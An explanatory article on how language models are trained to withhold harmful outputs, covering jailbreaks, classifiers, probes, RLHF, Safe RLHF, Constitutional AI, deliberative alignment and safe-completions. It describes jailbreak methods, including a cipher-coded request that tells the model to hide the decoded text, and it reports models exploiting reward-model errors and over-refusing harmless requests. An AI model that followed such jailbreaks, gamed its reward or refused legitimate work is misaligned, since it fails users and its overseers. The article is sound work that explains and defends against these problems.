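# Training language models to detect and withhold harmful outputs: refusal training, safety classifiers, and human versus automated feedback

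## What withholding a harmful output involves

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is built around a language model that its developer has trained further to answer people. The training that lets the model explain chemistry or repair software also gives it knowledge that some people could use to hurt others, so developers try to make it withhold certain answers, such as working instructions for weapons or for attacks on computer networks. The two main methods are refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline, and a companion classifier, a separate and usually smaller model trained to spot a harmful request or answer and stop it. Both kinds of training need examples judged by people or by models that apply written rules.

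### How a chat model comes to answer or refuse

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could follow. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so an answer of 500 tokens takes 500 rounds. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

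Under this procedure, the first word can appear before the full answer exists, and a response that starts innocently can turn harmful halfway through. Many newer models, however, write a long chain of thought before the visible answer, which gives them room to compare the request with the developer's rules. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, that more reasoning generally makes a model harder to jailbreak.

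The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two stages of training. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge but no particular tendency to answer questions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights using a smaller, more selective set of examples. Developers may supply example answers for the model to imitate, or let the model write answers and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning).

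Fine-tuning teaches a model to refuse by making the opening words of a refusal more likely when a prompt resembles the harmful ones in the training data. The knowledge needed to answer usually stays in the weights. If a developer fine-tunes the same base model for helpfulness alone, the result is a helpful-only model, which answers nearly anything. Developers keep such models in-house to write test data and to measure what an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed.

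### Jailbreaks, narrow and universal

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce content its developer meant it to withhold. Examples in Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) include very long prompts and odd capitalisation. Such tricks can work because a model refuses most reliably when a prompt resembles those it was trained to refuse, and a strange prompt may be unlike any of them.

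Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unblock one specific behaviour, from universal jailbreaks, which unblock a wide range. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define universal jailbreaks more strictly, as prompting strategies that reliably get past the safeguards on the vast majority of queries in a domain and draw out detailed, specific harmful information. They have in mind a non-expert attempting a complex scientific process, who cannot check whether an answer is right, needs help at many separate steps, and gains little from textbook generalities. A jailbreak that works on only one question in ten would not get this person through the process.

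Testers define "vast majority" differently. Timm and colleagues call a jailbreak universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one of five domains. In a public contest in February 2025, Anthropic required one strategy to obtain detailed answers to all eight of its questions. A jailbreak that obtained seven of the eight answers would pass the 75% mark but fail the contest, so counts of "universal jailbreaks" from different testers are not directly comparable.

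### Four places to stop an answer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a model from a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. Some checks sit inside the model and others in the system around it. There are four places for one:

- the model's own refusal;
- a companion classifier that reads the prompt or the response;
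- a probe, which reads the model's internal activations;
- the model's review of its own answer.

Suppose a user asks for a procedure that the developer's rules forbid, and disguises the request with a jailbreak. A companion classifier may check the prompt first. It scores how likely the prompt is to be harmful, and the system blocks the request if the score passes a threshold. Suppose also that the disguise keeps the score below the threshold.

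The main model now reads the prompt and, if its refusal training works, declines all or part of the request. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a training method that teaches the model to give as much help as the safety policy allows. OpenAI's reason was that a simple choice between answering and refusing works poorly in fields such as biology, where a general answer can be safe when a detailed one is not. If the jailbreak succeeds here too, the model begins to comply.

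At every token, the model computes a large set of intermediate numbers called activations. A probe takes a weighted sum of them and converts the sum into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, also from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that probes seem to pick up signals that text-reading classifiers miss, and that the two work better together than either does alone. A companion classifier can also read the response as the model writes it. Some read only the response, while an exchange classifier reads it together with the prompt, which helps when the answer is in a code that only the prompt explains.

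Finally, the system can have the model check its own finished answer. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026), the model reviews its answer in a new conversation containing only the answer and a request to check it for harmful content. If the answer fails the check, the user gets a refusal instead. The jailbreak prompt cannot steer the review directly because it is not in the new conversation.

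Commercial systems combine several of these checks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report released with three models, all three have refusal training. A fast classifier also scans every conversation for sensitive topics and passes suspicious conversations to a slower reasoning model, which can block the response. In the two larger models, classifiers that read activations can pause an answer partway through while a separate check decides whether it can continue. According to OpenAI's help page, the user sees a notice about additional safety checks, and then either the answer continues or the message "This content can't be shown" replaces it.

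The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) calls this layering defence-in-depth. How much it helps depends on whether the layers fail on the same requests. If two checks each miss 10% of harmful requests, 1% gets past both when their misses are independent, but 10% still does when the same disguise fools both. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers for this reason.

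### Blocking now and flagging later

All four checks can act before the user has the complete answer. Developers also search for misuse afterwards. A live check has to be fast and use little compute because every user waits for it, whereas a later review can take longer and compare many conversations. OpenAI runs automated systems that look for patterns no single message would reveal. It may send accounts that exceed a risk threshold to a deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer, and may revoke their access.

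Later review happens after the user has read the text, and how much that matters depends on the kind of harm. In its planning for biological misuse, OpenAI is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored troubleshooting, which refusals and bans would keep interrupting. That argument is weaker where a single answer causes most of the harm. If anyone can download a model's weights, they can also run it without live classifiers or later review.

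### Counting the mistakes

A check can miss harmful text (a false negative) or flag harmless text (a false positive). When a false positive leads the system to block a legitimate request, this is called over-refusal. OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), written shortly before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

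The invented counts below show how the usual measures relate. A classifier reads 100,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 500 | 99,400 | 99,900 |
| Total | 590 | 99,410 | 100,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the classifier catches, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it wrongly flags, 500 of 99,900, or about 0.5%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 90 of 590, or about 15%. Precision is low despite the low false positive rate because harmless exchanges outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. On a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless exchanges, the same classifier would flag 900 harmful exchanges and 5 harmless ones, for a precision above 99%. High precision on a balanced test set is therefore poor evidence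 of high precision on live traffic.

Recall should be reported with a false positive rate, because a classifier that flagged everything would have 100% recall. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5.6 monitoring system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases on a test set it had deliberately made difficult, but it does not give a false positive rate alongside those figures. On live traffic, the true label of each exchange is unknown, so developers often report the flag rate instead, which is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags. In the table, the flag rate is 0.59%, close to the false positive rate because harm is so rare. Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% on Anthropic's production traffic.

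Attack success rate is the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content under a stated grading rule. It is hard to interpret without knowing which defences the attacker faced. The jailbreak tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) target the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product. Results for the model alone can differ greatly from results for the full system. Under the best universal jailbreak from OpenAI's automated search, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark with blocking switched off and 10.0% with the safeguards on. After OpenAI added further defences, the figure for that one attack was 0%, but the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found other universal jailbreaks in every round of its own tests.

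An attacker's chance of success also rises with the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of succeeding and attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 40% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures and may do better. OpenAI therefore also reports a stricter score, in which the model passes only if it withstands every attack in a series.

The grading rule also matters, because a jailbroken model may comply and still give a useless answer. Cunningham and colleagues found that two jailbreaks cut Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. They therefore count an answer as harmful only if it meets at least half as many points on a marking list as the answer of a model without safeguards. Another model usually does the marking, and it makes mistakes. Timm and colleagues compared their automated grader with human labels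 on 600 responses and found that it wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. A grader with those error rates makes a jailbreak that works often look less dangerous than it is.

### Where the judgments come from

Refusal training and classifier training both depend on judgments about which outputs are harmful. People can supply these judgments, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where raters' judgments of a model's answers become the reward that trains it. Human judgment is a more direct source than automated feedback, but Bengio and colleagues point out that it can be inconsistent, incomplete or systematically wrong.

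The other source is automated feedback, in which a model applies written rules. For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden content (allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, for example) and had Claude generate training examples of each kind. To cover a new danger, a developer can edit the list and generate new examples. People still write the rules, and in this case a contractor also supplied harmless queries to reduce wrongful blocks.

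Automated methods of this kind are sometimes called "self-supervised", a term that fits them only loosely. Strictly, self-supervised learning takes its labels from the data themselves. The standard case is pre-training, where the label is the next token in the document. Ordinary text has no such label for harm, so in the usual automated methods a model supplies one, based on rules that people wrote.

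## Training refusals with human feedback

In early 2022, OpenAI and Anthropic described training language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's labellers prioritised helpfulness to the user when they judged training data, and the company was still exploring how to add refusals. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained models for helpfulness and harmlessness together.

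### From a comparison to a refusal

The developer first needs prompts, including harmful ones that the current model handles badly. Bai and colleagues paid crowdworkers to chat with the model and try to provoke harmful answers. The prompts should also include harmless requests that look dangerous, such as classifying a hateful text, or the model may learn to refuse anything on the subject. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, added such boundary cases to OpenAI's safety prompts for this reason.

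Next, the model writes two answers to each prompt and a rater picks one. Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to help most where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to state as rules. For example, a rater can often tell which of two replies to a worrying question is better without being able to define "harmful".

The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r, instead of token probabilities. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, converts two rewards into the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

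P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose that, for a harmful request, the reward model assigns a reward of 1.2 to a refusal and −0.3 to a compliant answer. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers the refusal is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 0.82. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce a loss, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the rater chose the refusal, the loss is 0.20. If the rater chose the compliant answer, the loss is 1.70, and the weights move much further. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both would not change the probability or the loss. A reward of 1.2 therefore means only that raters would probably prefer the answer to one with a lower reward, which does not establish that the answer is safe.

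In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts and the reward model scores each one. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), raises the probability of the tokens in answers that scored better than expected and lowers it for the rest. PPO also limits how much a single update can change the model. The model learns to refuse more often on the kinds of prompts where refusals score higher than other answers.

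### The penalty for drifting

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from its starting point. The training then maximises the average, over prompts and the model's own answers, of

r(prompt, answer) − β × log [ p_new(answer | prompt) / p_start(answer | prompt) ]

Here p_start is the probability that the starting model would write this answer, p_new is the probability that the model in training would write it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm, averaged over answers from the model in training, is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

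To continue the example, suppose training has made the refusal 30 times as likely as it was at the start and the compliant answer a tenth as likely. With β = 0.1, the rewards change as follows.

| Answer | Reward | Likelihood compared with the start | Penalty | Reward received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.20 | 30 times | 0.34 | 0.86 |
| Compliant answer | −0.30 | one tenth | −0.23 | −0.07 |

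The penalty on the compliant answer is negative because the model now writes it less often than before. The gap between the two answers has narrowed from 1.5 to 0.93, and it keeps narrowing as the model drifts further. If these were the only two possible answers, training would stop making refusals more likely once it had multiplied the starting odds of refusing by e^(1.5/β). That factor is about 3.3 million when β is 0.1 but only 4.5 when β is 1, so a model trained with a strong penalty can still comply fairly often.

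The penalty is used because a reward model is reliable only for text similar to what its raters saw. Bai and colleagues tested this by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting a reward model to each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, suggesting that the language model was exploiting errors in the reward model it was trained against. Bai and colleagues still set their penalty coefficient at only 0.001 and thought the penalty might be unnecessary. They relied more on fresh data, deploying new models about once a week and collecting new comparisons of their answers. The newer comparisons were harder to judge. The final reward model predicted the crowdworkers' choice 74% of the time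 on the earliest data and 67% on the latest.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked the model for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful and honest answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful answer, which the reward model then learned to score lower. The first round produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

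The helpfulness and harmlessness judgments conflicted. A reward model trained on only one set did significantly worse than chance on the other, meaning it tended to score the wrong answer higher. Training on a mixture largely solved this problem for the reward model, especially at larger sizes. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness data ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in their smallest model (13 million parameters) and by 1.5% in their largest (52 billion). The final language models were helpful and much harder to provoke into harmful responses than models trained for helpfulness alone.

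Earlier versions of the model gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive message, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had trained too hard on harmlessness and not hard enough on helpfulness. Replying "I can't answer that" scores well for harmlessness on nearly every harmful prompt, and a model can learn to do it easily because it only has to recognise that the prompt is harmful. Being helpful requires more training because it takes more skill.

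The way they collected the data made this worse. Raters picked the more harmful answer at each turn, so the conversations kept getting worse, and the model could learn from them what to avoid but not what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request was harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it. They recommended that others have raters choose the better answer instead, although early attempts had confused crowdworkers, who had to provoke harm and reward its absence at the same time. They partly addressed the problem themselves by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. OpenAI's later safe-completions also aim to go beyond a flat refusal.

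### Separating reward from cost

A developer who combines helpfulness and harmlessness into one score has to choose how to weight them, and weights that work early in training may not work later. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) keeps the two scores separate and adjusts their relative weight during training.

Their raters first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model, R. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks trained a cost model, C, which gives more harmful answers higher scores. Rankings alone can't give these scores a meaningful zero, so the safety marks are used to teach C to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below it.

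The training problem is then to make the average reward as high as possible while keeping the average cost at or below a limit. Dai and colleagues solved it with a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a weight that acts as the current price of harm. Leaving out the drift penalty, each answer in effect earns

R − λ × C

and λ changes as training proceeds. It rises when the model's average cost is over the limit and falls when the average is under it.

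In an example with invented numbers, a harmful request has two possible answers. The compliant answer has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1.5, and the refusal has a reward of −0.5 and a cost of −2. With λ at 0.5, compliance scores 1.25 and the refusal 0.5, so training favours compliance. If the model's answers are then too harmful on average, λ rises. Above a λ of about 0.71, the refusal scores higher, and at λ = 2 it scores 3.5 while compliance scores −1. Once the average cost is safely below the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more again, which guards against the over-training on harmlessness that Bai and colleagues ran into.

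Dai and colleagues ran three rounds on Alpaca-7B, a small open model. From the second round they tightened the cost limit and added prompts from their own red-teaming, because the model already handled most of the old ones. On their test prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo scores, computed from human evaluators' head-to-head comparisons, imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 in place of the adjustable multiplier. The extreme weights sacrificed one goal to the other, and even the moderate ones did less well than the multiplier, with GPT-4 as the judge.

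These results come from one small model answering single questions from a fixed test set. The set included some red-teaming prompts, but it cannot show how the model would fare against an attacker who adapts to its refusals. The safety condition also limits only the average across responses, so many very safe answers can offset a few dangerous ones. Dai and colleagues first wrote it as a limit on every response, but relaxed it because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the stricter version. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, one of the later methods that address this problem, which replaces the average with a high-confidence guarantee. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the adjustable multiplier to models that handle both images and text.

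### What human labels cost

Dai and colleagues hired annotators through a data-labelling firm. About 200 people applied, and 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answer key. They earned an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly two to two and a half times the local average. The firm checked every batch of labels. The researchers then rechecked at least 10% of each batch and accepted it only if they agreed with 90% of the labels they rechecked.

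As a rough illustration, if one comparison takes three minutes and a rater earns $8 an hour, 42,000 comparisons cost about $17,000 in wages. Recruitment, checking and repeat rounds add to this, and Dai and colleagues describe the overall expense as substantial. Labels also go out of date when a developer changes its policy on, say, medical questions. The old comparisons still train the model to follow the old policy, so someone has to find and redo them. Mu and colleagues give this as a reason for moving to automated feedback, which *Constitutional AI* (2022) had already used in place of human harmlessness labels.

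### Where raters disagree

Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. On a sample of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same answer only about 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. When the team reviewed its workforce, about 20 crowdworkers had produced some 80% of the data, so a small group's interpretation of "harmful" can shape a model that millions of people use.

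Raters agree somewhat more often when they judge helpfulness and safety separately. When Dai and colleagues asked for one overall preference, raters agreed with each other 61.65% of the time. With separate questions, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. A rater who sees a thorough answer to a dangerous question no longer has to decide whether thoroughness or danger matters more. Raters still disagreed on about a third of the judgments.

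*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement among raters, each with its own remedy. Some raters misunderstand the task, for instance by marking a harmless refusal as unsafe because the question was unsafe. Better training and checking can fix that. Sometimes the policy is ambiguous and the developer needs to rewrite it. For example, a ban on offensive language may leave unclear whether a teacher can quote it. Other raters understand the policy but hold different views about harm. The usual practice of taking a majority vote treats all three as noise.

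Raters can disagree widely about whether a conversation is safe. In one conversation from *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a user alluded to lynching and the chatbot replied cheerfully. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. Among Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of White raters. The groups were small (23 and 25 people), but a majority vote would hide even a large, real difference of this kind, and the verdict could depend on whom the developer hired. *DICES Dataset* (2023), a collection in which many people rated each conversation, also found that agreement varied by group. White raters agreed with one another significantly more than other raters did. Hiring experts may not resolve such disagreements. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts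 who rated mental-health answers disagreed because they used different professional frameworks.

A more basic worry is that some ratings may not reflect any view at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no settled opinion on, and gave different answers when asked again. In tests on two data sets of human ratings, removing the least consistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Removing raters at random would also flip some close votes. However, they also found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, and hiring more raters of the same kind would not average out that lean. They do not want developers to abandon RLHF, and they accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their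 concern is with value-laden questions, which include many judgments about harm.

### How vague instructions lead to over-refusal

Raters need a rule most when a request is borderline. Mu and colleagues explain that without one, raters fall back on personal biases, which can make the model overly cautious or judgmental. In one of their experiments, the instructions did not tell raters to consider where the user was, and some preferred replies about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not help someone in another country.

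Reinforcement learning can then turn raters' slight preference for a response into something the model does almost every time. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a refusal to some borderline question and 40% prefer an answer. The reward model that fits these votes scores the refusal higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the starting model refuses half the time and the KL penalty weight β is 0.1, full training multiplies the odds of refusing by (0.6/0.4)^(1/β), or about 58, and the model ends up refusing 98% of the time.

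The reward model may also learn the wrong reason for a preference. If most training prompts containing the word "kill" call for a refusal, it can learn to give low scores to helpful answers whenever the word appears, even if the request is harmless. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, says that several prominent models released in 2023 refused innocent questions in this way. A common test was to ask how to kill a process on a Linux computer, which means stopping a program. The book attributes such refusals to the training methods and the guidelines developers set for their data, and says the problem has since become less prominent. OpenAI warned in 2022 that models trained to refuse might also refuse innocuous instructions.

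The obvious remedy is to give raters more precise instructions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, recommends policy-specific guidelines and labels for individual rules where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. Mu and colleagues sketch such an instruction for requests that the model should refuse outright. On a scale from 1 to 7, the rater gives a 7 to a short apology with a statement that the model cannot help. The rater subtracts a point for each fault, such as a judgmental tone, and gives a 1 if the answer contains forbidden content. This instruction leaves less to the rater's temperament, and it is specific enough that a model could follow it too.

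### What people still do

Developers still use human raters. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) lists three jobs for crowd workers: preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Preference selection is the comparison task that Bai and colleagues used. The card also describes the goal of the later training stages as behaviour that matches the values in Claude's constitution, so Anthropic no longer leaves the meaning of "harmful" mainly to raters' intuition. The card does not report how many comparisons people make or how much those comparisons count in training.

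OpenAI describes its training data in similarly general terms. Its August 2026 report on updated GPT-5.6 models lists information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate, which covers much more than comparisons. People also supply some of the hardest tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on challenging requests from real traffic and human red-teaming, and found that it handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones.

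That improvement on both counts suggests that the tension Bai and colleagues measured can be reduced, though it has not disappeared. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

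## Training refusals with automated feedback

In RLHF, a human rater reads two answers and picks one. A language model can do the same job if the developer gives it both answers and a written rule for choosing. The later steps can stay the same, because the reward model learns from the choices whether a person or a model makes them. Models can also take over other human work, such as writing better answers to imitate or inventing new attacks to train against.

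### Constitutional AI: critique and revision

*Constitutional AI* describes how Anthropic replaced human judgments of harm in two stages, starting with a helpful-only model it had trained with RLHF. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful prompt, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then follows a fixed instruction to criticise its own answer, for example by pointing out anything unethical or illegal, and a second instruction to rewrite the answer accordingly. In the wifi case, the rewritten answer called the idea an invasion of privacy and advised against it.

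The model went through this cycle four times per prompt, each time with a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. Anthropic then fine-tuned a fresh pre-trained model on the prompts and rewritten answers, leaving out the critiques, so the model would learn to give the corrected answer straight away.

The first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. The critiques were often wrong or exaggerated, and large models did almost as well when they rewrote their answers without critiquing them first, so the method does not seem to need accurate self-criticism. Reward models trained on human ratings scored each further rewrite as more harmless but less helpful. Anthropic mixed ordinary helpful answers into the fine-tuning data to limit the loss of helpfulness.

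### Constitutional AI: preferences from a model

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate feedback model then gets the conversation, one principle and both answers, laid out as a multiple-choice question. One principle asks which answer "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Anthropic recorded how strongly the feedback model leaned towards each option:

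label for A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.6 and "B" a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75. The reward model is then trained to predict a 75% chance that A is better, so a close comparison creates a smaller gap in reward than a clear one. These graded labels worked much better than recording only the winner.

Anthropic also let the feedback model reason step by step before choosing. This made it more accurate but also nearly certain every time, because it had usually already picked a winner in its reasoning. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. To fix this, Anthropic forced every label to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a label of 99% implies a reward gap of 4.6, compared with 0.4 for a label of 60%.

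The feedback model produced 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, one for each harmful prompt. People wrote 42,496 of those prompts and a model wrote the rest. For helpfulness, Anthropic still used 135,296 comparisons made by people, about 43% of all comparisons.

Anthropic had crowdworkers compare the resulting models in conversation. At a given level of helpfulness, the models trained on AI feedback were less harmful than those trained on human labels, and they almost never gave evasive answers. After the first stage alone, the model was still more harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

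This comparison was somewhat unfair to the model trained on human labels. Its raters had in effect rewarded evasive replies, but for the new test, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The result is therefore good evidence that automated labels can train a harmless model, but weaker evidence that a model judges harm better than people do.

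Anthropic tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers, using 438 pairs that its researchers had written and ranked. Larger models did so more often. With step-by-step reasoning, the largest came close to the accuracy of reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

Automated labels did not prevent the model from exploiting its reward. When Anthropic trained the model for too long, it became overly harsh or added stock phrases to most of its replies to harmful prompts, assuring users they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Bai and colleagues had seen similar overreactions with human labels. With automated labels, Anthropic could rewrite the principles to discourage overreaction and generate new labels, which seemed to help.

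Two papers extend this approach. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 turns Claude's current constitution into 329 separately scored items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. One item covers overstating certainty and another facilitating harmful acts. AI feedback sets the initial weights, which a developer can then adjust, so it is easier to see which behaviour earns the reward. *Thomson* (2026) applies a constitution to contested issues in particular countries, such as Thailand and Turkey. Software writes a policy for each issue, people review a subset of the policies, and a testing tool generates as many provocative questions as the training needs.

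### Deliberative alignment: learning the policy itself

A model trained with Constitutional AI learns from answers and rewards that reflect the principles, and it has to work out the principles from those. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) gives this as one reason why models fall for jailbreaks and refuse harmless requests. Another is that a model that must answer at once cannot think through a difficult case. For its o-series reasoning models, beginning with o1, OpenAI taught the model the text of its safety policies and trained it to reason about them before answering. The training has five steps:

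1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It gives this model a prompt together with the policy for that kind of prompt. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the policy, and then an answer.
3. A judge model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI discards the poor ones.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the prompts, chains of thought and answers that remain.
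5. The model answers more prompts, and the judge's scores become the reward for reinforcement learning.

The fourth step puts the policy into the model's weights. Because the prompt no longer includes the policy, the model can reproduce the reasoning only if it has learned what the policy says. It can then recall the relevant rules without the developer supplying them in every conversation. No step requires a person to write or label an answer.

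OpenAI illustrates the result with a user who asked o1 how to take payments that the police could not trace. The user wrote the request in a simple letter-substitution code and told the model not to print the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the message, identified the attempt to trick it, went through the policy on facilitating wrongdoing and refused.

In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless questions. It scored close to the maximum on many of OpenAI's hardest safety tests. However, o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o and thought for longer, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from learning the policy.

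In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi notes that the jailbreaks in these tests were designed for models that do not reason about a policy. Attackers may find others that target the reasoning. A more serious objection is that one model writes the answers and another judges them, while people check the results only after training. If the policy is wrong or the judge misreads it, training will reinforce the mistake, and people will catch it later only if it shows in the answers. thezvi still considers the method excellent for teaching a model a fixed set of rules, but would not rely on it as the main way to align more capable systems. Some unsafe behaviour may also come from earlier in training. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes such behaviour to the base model and uses this attribution to make answers safer when the model runs.

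### Safe-completions: judging the answer instead of the request

Deliberative alignment, as OpenAI first used it, still taught the model to either comply or refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can go wrong. They asked o3 twice for the same technical figures about igniting a pyrotechnic material. Although the information would have been equally dangerous both times, o3 answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious.

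For GPT-5, OpenAI kept most of the deliberative alignment process but taught the model to answer in full, give general information without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing, changing the criterion from whether the user was seeking instructions to whether the response would make harm materially easier to carry out. The model may therefore describe in broad terms how car thieves work. If the user states an intention to hurt someone, it should refuse even information that the policy would otherwise allow.

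In reinforcement learning, one reward model scores the answer's safety, s, and another its helpfulness, h, both from 0 to 1. The reward is their product:

r = h × s

Helpfulness includes offering good alternatives, so a useful refusal can receive a moderate reward. The scores below are invented to show how the formula applies to different answers to one borderline request.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
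|---|---|---|---|
| Full operational detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| General overview | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

An answer with a severe violation gets zero reward, however helpful it is. Safe RLHF instead subtracts a weighted harm score from the reward, so a very helpful answer can still score well despite its harm when that weight is low. But multiplying helpfulness by safety does not rule out mild violations. In the last row, the extra detail raises helpfulness more than it lowers safety, so the answer scores slightly higher than the fully safe overview.

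Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, which differed only in their safety training. They used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and a reasoning model graded the responses. The safe-completion version was safer on dual-use prompts, where the user's intent is unclear, and about as safe on the rest. On malicious prompts, its safe answers scored over a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. Some of that gain comes from the scale, on which a flat refusal scores 1 and a refusal with safety advice scores 2.

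The one regression was on malicious prompts about illicit activity, where the safe-completion version gave unsafe answers slightly more often. Yuan and colleagues think these extra failures were mostly minor, as one would expect from a reward that tolerates mild violations.
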